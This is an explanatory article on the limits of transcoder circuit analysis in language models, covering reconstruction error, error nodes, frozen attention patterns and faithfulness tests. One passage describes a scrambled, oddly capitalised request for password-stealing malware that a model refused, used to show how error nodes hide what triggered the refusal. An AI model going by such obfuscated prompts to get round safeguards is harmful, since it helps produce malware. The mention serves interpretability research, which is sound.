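# Limits of transcoder circuit analysis: reconstruction error, attention patterns and faithfulness

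## How transcoders are used to trace circuits

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a neural network's internal computations produce its outputs. Its basic object is the circuit, a small set of connected components that together produce one behavior, such as completing an acronym or adding two numbers. Today's language models are transformers, which are stacks of attention layers and MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layers. Attention layers move information between words, and MLP layers process the information at each word separately. MLP layers have been hard to fit into circuits, so researchers trace circuits through a transcoder instead, a wide network trained to imitate one MLP layer while keeping nearly all of its units at zero on any given word. The transcoder's units are easier to interpret than those of the original layer.

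Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, turned an idea others had proposed into a working method. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) at the AI company Anthropic extended it in *Circuit Tracing* and applied it to a commercial model, Claude 3.5 Haiku. The method has three known weaknesses. Transcoders imitate the original model inexactly, the analysis takes the attention patterns as given, and matching the model's output does not prove that the transcoders work the way the model does.

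### Inside a transformer

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers called its embedding. From there every token position carries a running vector, the residual stream. Each layer reads from this stream and adds its result back in, so at any depth the stream is the sum of the original embedding and everything that earlier layers have written, as Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, emphasized. For one block of a typical model:

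$$x_{\text{mid}} = x_{\text{pre}} + \sum_{h} \text{attn}_h(x_{\text{pre}}), \qquad x_{\text{next}} = x_{\text{mid}} + \text{MLP}(x_{\text{mid}})$$

Here $h$ runs over the attention heads, the independent units of an attention layer. Because the residual stream is a sum, a researcher can calculate how much each earlier component contributed to the input of any later layer.

An attention head has two parts, the QK circuit and the OV circuit. The QK circuit computes a score for each earlier position from a "query" at the receiving token and a "key" at the source token, then passes the scores through a softmax, which turns them into positive weights that add up to one. These weights are the attention pattern. The OV circuit multiplies the source token's vector by a fixed matrix and adds the result, scaled by the weight, at the receiving position. The OV circuit is linear (doubling the input doubles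 the output), but the softmax is not. Transcoder analysis uses a method suggested by Elhage and colleagues, which is to run a model once to record the attention patterns and then again with those patterns held fixed. In a model with only attention layers, and ignoring normalization, the second run is a linear function of the input tokens.

The trick does not help with the MLP layers, where every neuron applies a nonlinear function. Single neurons are also hard to interpret, since many of them respond to several unrelated things. One explanation is superposition, in which a network can represent more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept a direction nearly at right angles to the others. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) demonstrated this in *Toy Models of Superposition*, using tiny networks that had to represent five concepts in two dimensions. When all five were usually present,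 the network kept the two most important and dropped the rest. When each was rare, it stored more than two, with some interference between them. If large models do the same, each concept is spread over many neurons, and each neuron helps represent many concepts.

### The transcoder and its loss

Before transcoders, researchers usually addressed superposition with sparse autoencoders (SAEs), networks that reconstruct a vector of activations from a small number of active features. SAE features are often interpretable, but each tends to be a mixture of many neurons. To link an SAE feature before an MLP layer to one after it, a researcher must trace the connection through the whole layer, and its strength changes from prompt to prompt. Dunefsky and colleagues give the example of a feature for Polish surnames that triggers a later feature in an experiment on one prompt. Researchers can't tell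 from this experiment whether English surnames would also trigger the later feature, or whether the Polish feature sometimes fires on other prompts without triggering it.

A transcoder replaces the layer instead of describing the vectors on either side of it. For an MLP input $x$, it computes

$$z(x) = \text{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \text{TC}(x) = W_{\text{dec}}\,z(x) + b_{\text{dec}}$$

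ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. Each entry of $z$ is the activation of one feature. Feature $i$ has an encoder vector $f_{\text{enc}}^{(i)}$, a row of $W_{\text{enc}}$, which determines how strongly it fires, and a decoder vector $f_{\text{dec}}^{(i)}$, a column of $W_{\text{dec}}$, which it writes to the residual stream in proportion to its activation. There are usually far more features than the stream has dimensions. Training minimizes

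$$\mathcal{L}(x) = \lVert \text{MLP}(x) - \text{TC}(x) \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z(x) \rVert_1$$

The first term is the squared error between the layer's true output and the transcoder's. The second is the sum of the feature activations, which pushes most of them to zero. The constant $\lambda$ weights the second term. A larger value leaves fewer features active per token but worsens the fit, so some reconstruction error is inherent in the design.

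An SAE can have exactly the same equations as a transcoder, but it is trained to reproduce its own input, so the first term of its loss is $\lVert x - \text{SAE}(x) \rVert_2^2$. It therefore learns what a vector contains, whereas a transcoder learns how a layer transforms that vector.

This change of target seems to do little harm to accuracy or interpretability. Dunefsky and colleagues trained transcoders and SAEs on three models of up to 1.4 billion parameters and measured how much each model's prediction loss rose when they substituted each one in. At equal sparsity the transcoders did as well as the SAEs or better, although the researchers had tuned the learning rate only on transcoders. They also tried to interpret 50 random features from each without knowing which was which, and found a clear pattern in 41 transcoder features and 38 SAE features.

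### The link between two features

Take a feature $j$ in the transcoder of a late layer. Leaving out its constant bias, and assuming that it is active so that the ReLU has no effect, its activation is the dot product $f_{\text{enc}}^{(j)} \cdot x_{\text{mid}}$. The vector $x_{\text{mid}}$ is a sum, and one of its terms is the output of an earlier MLP layer. If that layer's transcoder is a good enough approximation, its features can stand in for the MLP output:

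$$f_{\text{enc}}^{(j)} \cdot \text{MLP}(x) \;\approx\; \sum_i z_i(x)\,\bigl(f_{\text{dec}}^{(i)} \cdot f_{\text{enc}}^{(j)}\bigr)$$

The contribution of an earlier feature $i$ to a later feature $j$ at the same token is $i$'s activation times the dot product of $i$'s decoder vector with $j$'s encoder vector. The decoder bias adds only a constant. The trained weights fix the dot product, so only the activation changes between prompts.

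In a made-up example with a three-dimensional residual stream, features A and C are in an early layer, B is in a later one, and nothing else writes to the stream. A has decoder vector (2, 0, 1), C has decoder vector (0, 3, 0), and B has encoder vector (1, −1, 0.5) and bias −1. The link from A to B is 2×1 + 0×(−1) + 1×0.5 = 2.5, and the link from C to B is 3×(−1) = −3.

| | Activation of A | Activation of C | A's contribution to B | C's contribution to B | Sum with bias | Activation of B |
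|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt 1 | 4 | 2 | +10 | −6 | 3 | 3 |
| Prompt 2 | 4 | 0 | +10 | 0 | 9 | 9 |
| Prompt 3 | 0.4 | 2 | +1 | −6 | −6 | 0 |

The links 2.5 and −3 stay fixed while the activations change. On the third prompt, the formula still gives A a contribution of +1 even though B is inactive, so the derivation has to assume an active target.

The prompt-independent factor can be misleading on its own. Ameisen and colleagues found that many of the largest dot products connect features with no evident relation. Millions of features share one residual stream, so two of them can have a large dot product yet never fire on the same text, in which case the connection has no effect on what the model does.

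The same method links features to the input vocabulary. The dot product of a feature's encoder vector with each token embedding shows which tokens would activate the feature directly. For one feature in the first layer of GPT2-small, the top tokens were "oglu", "owsky", "zyk", "chenko" and "kowski", all endings of European surnames.

To build a circuit, Dunefsky and colleagues start from one feature, find the earlier features that contribute most to it, and repeat this for each of those. They use a similar formula for contributions that arrive through attention heads. They tested the method on a feature from the ninth of GPT2-small's 12 layers without looking at any text on which it fires. The circuit led back to features for semicolons at the current token and for years, surnames and an opening parenthesis at earlier tokens. They guessed that the feature fires on semicolons inside citations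 such as "(Vaswani et al. 2017; Elhage et al. 2021)", and then confirmed this by checking the texts that activated it most.

### Cross-layer transcoders

A transcoder of this kind reads and writes at a single layer, so it is called a per-layer transcoder. Models often keep a concept in the residual stream over many layers and reinforce it, so a set of per-layer transcoders represents the same concept repeatedly. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", Ameisen and colleagues found a path of length seven consisting entirely of Copenhagen features.

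Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, had described a way to shorten such chains. In a cross-layer transcoder each feature reads the stream at one layer but has a separate decoder vector for that layer and for every later one. The reconstruction of the MLP output at layer $\ell$ is then

$$\hat{y}^{\,\ell} = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell' \to \ell}\, a^{\ell'}$$

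where $a^{\ell'}$ holds the activations of the features that read at layer $\ell'$. All layers train together, on the sum of their squared errors plus a sparsity penalty. The Copenhagen chain collapses into features of the first layer.

The extra decoders require more compute, since a cross-layer transcoder has about $L/2$ times as many decoder parameters as per-layer transcoders with the same number of features, where $L$ is the number of layers. Ameisen and colleagues estimated that training would take 210 hours on an H100 chip for a model with 2 billion parameters, and about 3,800 hours for one with 9 billion and a larger set of features. They judged the extra compute worthwhile because a cross-layer transcoder needs fewer features for a given quality. A less obvious drawback, which Lindsey and colleagues noted at the outset, is that the causes and effects in the shorter chain probably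 differ from those in the original model.

### The local replacement model

Replacing every MLP layer with transcoders, whether per-layer or cross-layer, produces a replacement model. Its outputs drift from the original model's because each transcoder's errors change the residual stream that later transcoders read. With the largest cross-layer transcoder that Ameisen and colleagues trained for an 18-layer research model, the replacement model's most likely next token matched the original's on half of the test prompts. This is a weak basis for explaining the original model, so they build a local replacement model, which is closer to the original but holds for only one prompt. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) describes how to build one with per-layer transcoders. The first step is to run the original model on the prompt to get the values used in later steps.

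To trace a circuit, researchers first replace the MLP layers with transcoders, so an earlier feature's effect on a later one no longer passes through thousands of nonlinear neurons. Each feature still has its own nonlinearity, a ReLU or similar threshold, so the links are linear only up to the feature's pre-activation, the value that goes into that function.

Attention also makes a feature's effects nonlinear. A feature can alter an attention pattern through a product of queries and keys followed by a softmax, so doubling the feature would not double the effect. Holding the patterns constant at their values from the original run reduces each head to a weighted sum of OV outputs, which is linear. Normalization causes a similar problem because, before a layer reads the residual stream, the model divides the vector by a measure of its size, which depends on everything written so far. Holding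 the divisor at its original value turns the division into multiplication by a constant.

The last step adds back, at every layer and token, the difference between the true MLP output and the transcoder's, so that every activation and output on this prompt matches the original model's exactly. Without these error terms, the residual stream would drift from the original, and the links would add up to activations that the original model never had. The error terms are constants, so the links stay linear, but the constants would be wrong on any other prompt. Ameisen and colleagues compare the result to a Taylor approximation, which agrees with a function near one point and departs from it further away.

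An attribution graph is a map of the linear effects in this model. Its nodes are the active features, the token embeddings, the error terms and the candidate output tokens. For per-layer transcoders the edge from a source feature $s$ to a target feature $t$ has the weight

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s \,\bigl(f_{\text{dec}}^{(s)}\bigr)^{\top} J \, f_{\text{enc}}^{(t)}$$

Here $a_s$ is the source's activation and $J$ is a Jacobian, a matrix of derivatives that describes how a small change in the residual stream at the source's position affects the stream at the target's position. The MLP outputs, attention patterns and normalization divisors are held constant. Along the residual stream alone, $J$ is the identity matrix, apart from normalization, and the formula reduces to the dot product in the worked example. Attention heads with frozen patterns add more paths from source to target. For cross-layer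 transcoders, the weight is a sum over the layers that the source writes to before the target reads.

Full graphs can have millions of edges even on short prompts, so researchers prune them. The default settings in *Circuit Tracing* remove about 90% of the nodes and reduce the behavior explained by roughly 20%. Hanna and Ameisen applied the method to Qwen-3 models with up to 14 billion parameters. Computing a graph took between a few seconds and two minutes. For the prompt "Someone who handles financial records is", the largest model's graph contained a path from features for "accountant" to features that promote "an" over "a". Setting such features to zero lowered the probability of the correct article on prompts that call for "an". *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) and *DifFRACT* (2026), which studies image generators, extend the method beyond text. *What Happens Inside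 Agent Memory?* (2026) uses it to study how AI agents handle memory.

### What the 2024 paper conceded

Dunefsky and colleagues acknowledged the main weaknesses of their method. A transcoder is an approximation, and they wrote that its error "may lose key information". They estimated that this does about as much damage as it does with SAEs, measured by the change in loss, but left a comparison of the errors themselves to later work. Their analysis treats attention patterns as fixed and does not examine how the model computes them. The evidence for the circuits came from a few qualitative case studies: nine blind exercises like the one on citations, and a reanalysis of how GPT2-small completes "The war lasted from 1737 to 17" with a later year. In the reanalysis, a handful of transcoder features recovered most of the model's performance on the task, but even the full transcoder did not recover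 all of it. The local replacement model adds the missing error back on each prompt without explaining it, and it also keeps attention patterns fixed.

The 2024 paper uses "faithfulness" to mean output fidelity, which is how closely a replacement reproduces the original's outputs or loss. Ameisen and colleagues use a stricter term, "mechanistic faithfulness", to mean that the replacement reaches its outputs by the same internal steps as the original. Even perfect output fidelity does not guarantee this.

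## Reconstruction error and what it hides

A transcoder's features reproduce most of an MLP layer's output. Replacing one layer with its transcoder modestly harms the model's predictions, and replacing every layer harms them much more. On some prompts, the reconstruction error hides nearly the whole circuit.

### Replacing one layer

To measure the harm, researchers put a transcoder in place of one MLP layer and see how much worse the model becomes at predicting text. The usual yardstick is the cross-entropy loss, the average of $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. They run the original model on a large body of text, run it again with the transcoder spliced in, and take the difference:

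$$\Delta L = L_{\text{spliced}} - L_{\text{original}}$$

A rise in loss of 0.1 nats means that the geometric mean of the correct token's probability falls by about 10%, since $e^{-0.1} \approx 0.90$.

Dunefsky and colleagues measured this rise on 3.2 million tokens of web text for GPT2-small and two Pythia models. As a worst case, they also replaced the layer's output with its average over the dataset, which removes everything the layer does in response to a particular token. The transcoders' advantage over SAEs seemed to be greater in the larger models.

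SAEs are an undemanding benchmark, though. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that replacing activations with SAE reconstructions raised the loss by between 0.08 and 0.24 nats across nine models. These increases matter because late in training even a small drop in loss takes a great deal of compute. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun et al., 2026) cites an SAE with 16 million features that replaced a single layer of GPT-4. The altered model predicted text no better than GPT-4 had after 10% of its training compute.

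An average over millions of tokens can also hide what happens on a particular task, as in Dunefsky and colleagues' reanalysis of the prompt "The war lasted from 1737 to 17". They wrote 100 versions of the prompt, one for each year of the century, and studied the transcoder for layer 10 of GPT2-small, counting from zero. They ranked its features by how much their activations varied between prompts, kept the top few and set the rest to zero. Their score was the probability the model gave to later years minus the probability it gave to earlier ones.

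With fewer than 24 features, the transcoder scored higher than the same number of the layer's own neurons. Adding the 24th feature, tc10[5315], made the score drop sharply. The three top-ranked features fire on years in a certain range and promote the years that follow, but tc10[5315] promotes all two-digit years about equally, which may be why adding it lowers the score. Adding features to a circuit therefore doesn't always bring it closer to the original model.

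These are early results, from small models and a simple training recipe. Papers on later transcoders more often state the error as the fraction of the output's variance that the transcoder leaves unexplained:

$$\text{FVU} = \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert y - \hat{y} \rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert y - \bar{y} \rVert^2}$$

Here $y$ is the MLP's true output, $\hat{y}$ is the transcoder's output and $\bar{y}$ is the average MLP output. A perfect transcoder scores 0, and one that always outputs the average scores 1. Dividing by the variance makes scores comparable across layers. In the image generator that *DifFRACT* studies, MLP outputs vary so much in size between layers that the squared errors of equally good transcoders could differ by a factor of about 170.

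The fraction is an imperfect guide to the rise in loss because it counts errors in every direction equally, while later layers respond much more to some directions than to others. Pruning neurons can disturb a model's output less than using a transcoder does, even when pruning causes the larger error.

### Replacing every layer

Circuit tracing needs transcoders at every layer. The largest cross-layer transcoder that Ameisen and colleagues trained for their 18-layer research model had 10 million features, of which an average of 88 were active on each token. Its reconstruction error was about 11.5%.

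The replacement model's top token matched the original model's on half of the test prompts. These prompts were short passages from the Pile, an open collection of training text, with books removed. To filter out "boring" tokens, the researchers kept only cases where the original model predicted the next token correctly but with less than 80% confidence. Agreement would probably be higher on ordinary text, where many tokens are nearly certain. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, a transcoder with 30 million features, 235 of them active per token, still had a reconstruction error of 21.7%.

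Cross-layer transcoders for open models have errors at least as large. *CLT-Forge* (Draye, Palit and colleagues, 2026), which presents a software library for training them, reports errors of roughly 20% to 30% on GPT-2 and a one-billion-parameter Llama model. In November 2026, *Cross-Layer TopK* (Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues) reported an error of 27.07% on Qwen3-8B-Base, with about 1.2 million features in total.

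Averaging reconstruction error across layers hides large differences between them. When Zhuo and colleagues gave each of Qwen's 36 layers the same number of active features, the error was about 5% to 12% in the first few layers, more than 40% in layers 15 to 19, and under 4% in the last layer. Ameisen and colleagues found that the middle layers of their models tend to hold the more abstract features. If the same is true of Qwen, the error is largest in the layers that hold those features.

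Errors also compound from layer to layer. Leave out attention and normalization, and write $x_\ell$ for the original residual stream at layer $\ell$ and $\delta_\ell$ for the replacement model's deviation from it. Each layer adds its output to the stream, so

$$\delta_{\ell+1} = \delta_\ell + \bigl[\text{TC}_\ell(x_\ell + \delta_\ell) - \text{TC}_\ell(x_\ell)\bigr] + \bigl[\text{TC}_\ell(x_\ell) - \text{MLP}_\ell(x_\ell)\bigr]$$

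The last bracket is the new error at this layer, which training minimizes. The first bracket is the transcoder's response to errors from earlier layers. Standard training does not measure this response because it uses only activations from the original model. A small deviation can push a feature below its threshold, and later features that depend on it may then fail to fire. In a full replacement model, the attention patterns also shift because the attention layers recompute them from the altered stream.

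The same thing happens in image models. In *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?* (2026), both per-layer and cross-layer transcoders kept an image classifier close to its original accuracy when they replaced only late layers, but accuracy fell when they replaced every layer at every position in the image.

### Error nodes

The errors that researchers add back for a single prompt appear in the attribution graph as error nodes, one for each layer and token. A node with error $\varepsilon$ has an edge of weight $\varepsilon^{\top} J f_{\text{enc}}^{(t)}$ to a later feature $t$. Error nodes have no incoming edges because the method does not explain how the errors arose, so researchers cannot trace a circuit back past them.

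Ameisen and colleagues introduced two scores for how much of a graph is free of error. Both begin by taking the absolute value of every edge and scaling the edges into each node so that they add up to one. If $\hat{A}$ is the resulting matrix, the total influence of one node on another, over paths of every length, is an entry of

$$B = \hat{A} + \hat{A}^2 + \hat{A}^3 + \cdots$$

For an output token $t$, the scores are

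$$\text{Completeness} = \frac{\sum_v B_{t,v}\, f_v}{\sum_v B_{t,v}}, \qquad \text{Replacement} = \sum_{e} B_{t,e}$$

In the first formula, $f_v$ is the share of node $v$'s direct input that comes from features and token embeddings instead of errors. Completeness is the average of this share, with more weight on nodes that influence the output more and a weight of one on the output itself. In the second formula, $e$ runs over the token embeddings. The replacement score is the share of influence that travels all the way from the prompt to the output instead of starting at an error node.

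Completeness can be much higher than the share of influence that stays free of error over several steps. Suppose every node gets 20% of its input from error nodes, so completeness is 0.8. If we trace back from the output, 0.8 of the influence is free of error after one step, but only $0.8^2 = 0.64$ after two steps and $0.8^4 \approx 0.41$ after four.

Ameisen and colleagues give scores for one representative prompt, "Examiner interviews are available via". The cross-layer graph had a completeness of 0.80 and a replacement score of 0.61, and the per-layer graph had 0.78 and 0.37. The two graphs lose almost the same share at each step, so the large gap in replacement scores probably comes from path length. On a different prompt, the average path had 2.3 steps with the cross-layer transcoder and 3.7 with per-layer ones. Raising the completeness scores to these powers gives $0.80^{2.3} \approx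 0.60$ and $0.78^{3.7} \approx 0.40$, close to the actual replacement scores. A cross-layer transcoder shortens paths by merging steps that the original model may take separately, as with the chain of Copenhagen features, so a higher replacement score is weak evidence that a graph matches the model's own mechanism.

Zhuo and colleagues computed both scores on the same 100 prompts for four cross-layer transcoders, which differ in how they choose the active features. JumpReLU gives each feature a learned threshold. Per-Layer TopK keeps the ten strongest features in each layer, while Cross-Layer TopK keeps the 360 strongest across all layers, so the harder middle layers can have more. Cross-Layer BatchTopK keeps a set number of the strongest features across a whole batch of tokens during training and uses fixed thresholds afterward.

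| Design | Active features per token | Error | Replacement | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JumpReLU | 452 | 32.17% | 0.589 | 0.897 |
| Per-Layer TopK | 360 | 27.64% | 0.577 | 0.894 |
| Cross-Layer BatchTopK | 289 | 29.04% | 0.578 | 0.889 |
| Cross-Layer TopK | 360 | 27.07% | 0.617 | 0.902 |

Even in the best case, 38% of the influence on the output came from error nodes. JumpReLU had the second-highest replacement score despite the largest error. Zhuo and colleagues attribute this to its extra active features, which can let more influence pass through features even if the fit is worse. Scores from different papers are also hard to compare. Draye and colleagues report about 0.8 for replacement and 0.95 for completeness with errors of a similar size, but they used smaller models and different prompts.

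An average can also hide a complete failure on an individual prompt. Ameisen and colleagues tried a request for malware that searches for passwords, written with scrambled letters and erratic capitals. The model refused, and the graph showed active features related to refusal at the start of its reply. But almost every node on the scrambled words was an error node, so the researchers could not tell what in the request had triggered the refusal. They note that the prompt is unlike the transcoder's training text, so a poor fit is unsurprising. Attempts to get around a model's safeguards often look unusual in this way, so the failure is a practical problem for anyone studying them. Error nodes can also block attempts to trace what determines an attention pattern.

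### Testing the local replacement model

The local replacement model matches the original exactly because the transcoder's error is added back in. Any transcoder would produce the same match, even one that always outputs zero. To learn whether the features play the roles the graph assigns them, researchers have to change something and see whether the original model responds as the graph predicts.

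For each of 20 prompts, Ameisen and colleagues switched off each feature in the graph in turn and measured how much later features changed in the original model. They compared these changes with the graph's influence scores for the same pairs of features. The two sets of rankings had a Spearman correlation of 0.72, where 1 means the rankings are identical.

That makes the graph a fairly good guide to which features affect which, but some of the agreement between the graph and the experiment is automatic. The researchers held attention patterns fixed, so a feature's direct effect on a later one depends on the same decoder and encoder vectors in both, and they point out that such effects are almost certain to appear. A more informative test is whether indirect effects also appear, where one feature changes a second, which then changes a third.

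A broader experiment compared the whole local replacement model with the original model. The researchers made the same change to the residual stream of both, for example by altering an early feature, and measured how later activations changed. One layer later, the changes in the two models had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 (1 means the same direction, 0 means unrelated directions) and a normalized squared error of about 0.4. These figures are consistent with each other, since the squared difference between two vectors of equal length with a cosine of 0.8 is $2 - 2 \times 0.8 = 0.4$ times their squared length.

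The two models agreed less with each further layer. The directions of the movements diverged gradually, while their sizes could end up very different. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that the sizes diverge because the local replacement model does not recompute the normalization divisors. Per-layer transcoders did about as well on direction. They had lower squared error one layer on, but in the largest per-layer transcoders the errors then built up slightly faster. The researchers froze the attention patterns in both models, so the experiment leaves out any disagreement that changes in attention would cause.

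The researchers' experiments on particular circuits, such as those for acronyms and addition, mostly matched the graphs' predictions. These were easier tests, because the researchers usually changed whole groups of features at once, looked only at the direction of the effect, and chose the layer where it was strongest. Setting features to zero was often not enough to change the model's answer, so they had to use a negative multiple of the original activation. They suspect that the features capture only part of the mechanism.

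### Ways to lower the error

The most direct way to reduce reconstruction error is to train a larger transcoder. Zhuo and colleagues trained versions with between 8,192 and 32,768 features per layer and found that each doubling cut the error by about 11% of its value. Doubling the number of active features cut it by about 9% but made the graphs more crowded. If the trend for total features continued, halving the error would take about 76 times as many features. A lower error also may not mean a closer match to the original model's mechanisms. In the experiment with the two models, the largest transcoders of Ameisen and colleagues were slightly worse than smaller ones at matching the direction of the original model's response, and clearly worse at matching its size.

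Other remedies change the architecture. Apart from a constant bias, a transcoder with $K$ active features outputs a combination of $K$ decoder vectors. As Oldfield, Im and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Interpretability Without Sacrifice*, point out, this confines each output to a $K$-dimensional subspace, which may be too small to approximate the layer well. A skip transcoder eases the restriction by adding a linear map from the layer's input to its output:

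$$\text{TC}_{\text{skip}}(x) = W_{\text{dec}}\,z(x) + W_{\text{skip}}\,x + b_{\text{dec}}$$

*Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability* (Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose, 2025) found that skip transcoders offer a better tradeoff between interpretability and the rise in loss. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) released skip transcoders for every layer of Google's Gemma 3 models, which have from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. It argues that the skip transcoder's linear map makes circuits cleaner because the features can then mainly represent what is new or nonlinear. The map keeps the links between features linear, but it is a dense matrix, so the features do not describe the part of the layer's computation that the map performs.

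Oldfield and colleagues go further and replace each feature's decoder vector with a whole matrix, which acts on a dense set of neurons. On four models with up to 3 billion parameters, this design raised the loss less than transcoders or skip transcoders did at the same sparsity, and it scored about as well on tests of whether its units specialize in particular concepts. However, an earlier feature's effect on a later one would again have to pass through dense, nonlinear neurons, which is the problem transcoders were meant to remove. Sparse mixtures of linear transforms are another alternative to transcoders.

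Researchers can also train transcoders to match the model's final output. *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* (2026) penalizes the divergence between the output probabilities of the original model and those of the model with transcoders. It adds a "bridging loss", computed by feeding activations from one model through the remaining layers of the other, so that the transcoders learn to work with each other's errors. McDougall and colleagues used a similar output penalty to fine-tune some of their transcoders after ordinary training.

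Training on outputs has its own drawback, because transcoders can overfit to the training objective. Bushnaq and colleagues found this in a four-layer model with 67 million parameters. They replaced all four MLP layers at once and compared transcoders with their own method, which splits the model's weights into simple parts. Their method raised the loss less than transcoders with standard training did at a given sparsity, however they counted active parts. It no longer had a clear lead when they trained both on the same objectives, including the final output. But the transcoders then did worse when evaluated on a different objective from the one they were trained on.

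## Attention patterns held fixed and left unexplained

An attribution graph shows a transcoder's reconstruction errors as error nodes, but it has no equivalent node for what it leaves unexplained about attention. The local replacement model copies every attention pattern from the original run, so the graph can show what information a head moved but not why the head attended where it did, which on some prompts is most of the computation.

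### Attribution through an attention head

Suppose feature $s$ fires at one token and feature $t$ fires at a later one. Leaving out normalization, the formula that Dunefsky and colleagues derived gives the contribution of $s$ to $t$ through a single attention head $h$ as

$$A^{(h)}_{s \to t} = a_s \;\alpha_h \;\bigl(f_{\text{enc}}^{(t)}\bigr)^{\top} W_{OV}^{h}\, f_{\text{dec}}^{(s)}$$

Here $a_s$ is the source feature's activation, and $\alpha_h$ is the attention weight from the later token to the earlier one. The remaining factor, the OV term, measures how strongly the source's decoder vector activates the target after the head's OV matrix transforms it. The OV term is the same on every prompt, but the activation and the attention weight vary. The graph explains the activation through the source feature's incoming edges, but no edges lead into the attention weight, which enters the formula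 as an unexplained constant.

Dunefsky and colleagues argued that the OV circuit alone is still "extremely informative", and their analysis of the prompt "The war lasted from 1737 to 17" gives this some support. One head in GPT2-small passes information about the starting year to the MLP layer they studied. Using only the trained weights, they looked for the first-layer features with the strongest links through this head. Several of these features respond to two-digit numbers, which make up only 100 of the model's more than 50,000 tokens. This analysis shows what information the head moves but doesn't explain how the head attends to the year.

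A made-up example shows what freezing leaves out. The prompt is "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", and one head at the last token divides its attention between "Sally", with a score of 3, and another token, with a score of 1. The softmax turns these scores into weights:

$$\frac{e^3}{e^3 + e^1} \approx 0.88, \qquad \frac{e^1}{e^3 + e^1} \approx 0.12$$

Now suppose 2 of the 3 points come from a feature that marks "Sally" as an aunt's name. Without this feature, both scores are 1, so both weights are 0.5. If the activation times the OV term is 10, the head's contribution to the answer "Sally" falls from 8.8 to 5. The frozen graph still uses the weight 0.88 and predicts 8.8, so a feature responsible for much of the answer seems to contribute nothing through this head.

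### When attention is the main step

Ameisen and colleagues ran the Aunt Sally prompt on Claude 3.5 Haiku, which correctly continued with "Sally". The graph had direct edges from "Sally" features to the output and to features that promote saying "Sally", so it showed that the model said "Sally" because the word had appeared earlier. It did not show that "Aunt" came before the earlier "Sally" and is also the current token. Attention heads that find such a match and copy what came next are called induction heads. Earlier methods had explained them in small attention-only models, so Ameisen and colleagues concede that their method could be seen as a step backward here.

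The mechanism is harder to guess in their second example, a multiple-choice question about the year World War II ended. The options are (A) 1776, (B) 1945 and (C) 1865, and the model answers "B". The graph traced the answer to the token "B" and to a feature that fires on tokens following "(b)", but it did not show how the model identified 1945 as correct. The researchers manually found three features that fire on correct answers to multiple-choice questions. Interventions showed that these features were important, but the researchers could only guess how they affected attention.

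Freezing attention patterns can also make an important word look irrelevant. When the model abbreviated "The National Digital Analytics Group" as "NDAG", "National" had very little influence in the graph on "DAG", the part the model had to complete. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that the word mainly affects where the model attends.

The researchers defend freezing attention patterns by pointing out that it does little harm when attention is not central to the computation, and they chose most of their case studies with this in mind. The success of those studies is therefore weak evidence of how well the method would work on randomly chosen prompts. The researchers report "many cases" in which frozen attention made their graphs essentially useless, and they suspect that such cases are common.

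### Explaining attention scores with pairs of features

Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, extended attribution graphs to cover the missing step. Their method uses the fact that an attention score, before the softmax, is a product of two residual stream vectors, one at the attending token (the query side) and one at the attended token (the key side). If each vector is a sum of features, the score is a sum over pairs of features:

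$$x_q^{\top} W_{QK}\, x_k = \sum_{i,j} a_i^{q}\, a_j^{k}\,\bigl(v_i^{\top} W_{QK}\, v_j\bigr) + \text{terms with a bias or an error}$$

Here $v_i$ is the vector of feature $i$, $a_i^q$ and $a_j^k$ are feature activations on the query and key sides, and $W_{QK}$ is the head's combined query-key matrix. Each term is a QK attribution, and the terms add up to the score. In the made-up example, one pair of features might supply 2 of the 3 points for "Sally", and a general bias toward names might supply the rest.

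With 100 active features at each token, a single attention score has 10,000 feature pairs, so Kamath and colleagues list the largest first. To shorten the list, a 2024 method cited in *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) used a learned sparse mask to pick out matching features.

To use these lists, researchers also need to know which heads matter for a given edge. This is difficult in a transcoder graph because an edge can span many layers, and at each attention layer in between, the information can stay in the residual stream or pass through any one of the heads. With 12 heads per layer and five attention layers between two features, there are up to $13^5 = 371{,}293$ combinations, before counting the different tokens a path can visit. A single backward pass gives the total effect of all the paths, but separating them is impractical. Cross-layer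 transcoders have the same problem.

Kamath and colleagues added features at every layer so that no edge could pass through more than one attention head in a row. Two of the three methods they tried, SAEs on the outputs of attention layers and a transcoder-like replacement for those layers, let errors build up in the residual stream until error nodes dominated the graphs. They settled on the third, SAEs trained on the residual stream at each layer. An edge between adjacent layers then splits into a part that stays in the residual stream, a part that goes through the MLP layer and a part for each attention head. Each head's part, called its head loading, is the product of the two features' activations, the attention weight and an OV term.

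This choice gives up the main advantage of transcoders. Links through MLP layers are no longer linear, so they may be hard to interpret or may hold only for the prompt being analyzed.

### Testing the explanations by steering

On the Aunt Sally prompt, the QK attributions suggested that the important heads attended both to names in general and to names of aunts and uncles in particular. To test this, Kamath and colleagues scaled down the "name of aunt/uncle" features on the token "Sally", but only where the selected heads computed their attention. The model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted generic aunt names instead.

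They had to intervene on roughly 3% to 10% of the model's heads to get this effect, but on fewer than half as many when they froze the attention patterns of all the other heads. They suspect that when one head stops attending to "Sally", later heads compensate by attending to it instead. An analysis with frozen attention can't detect this compensation, so it may exaggerate how much the model depends on a particular head.

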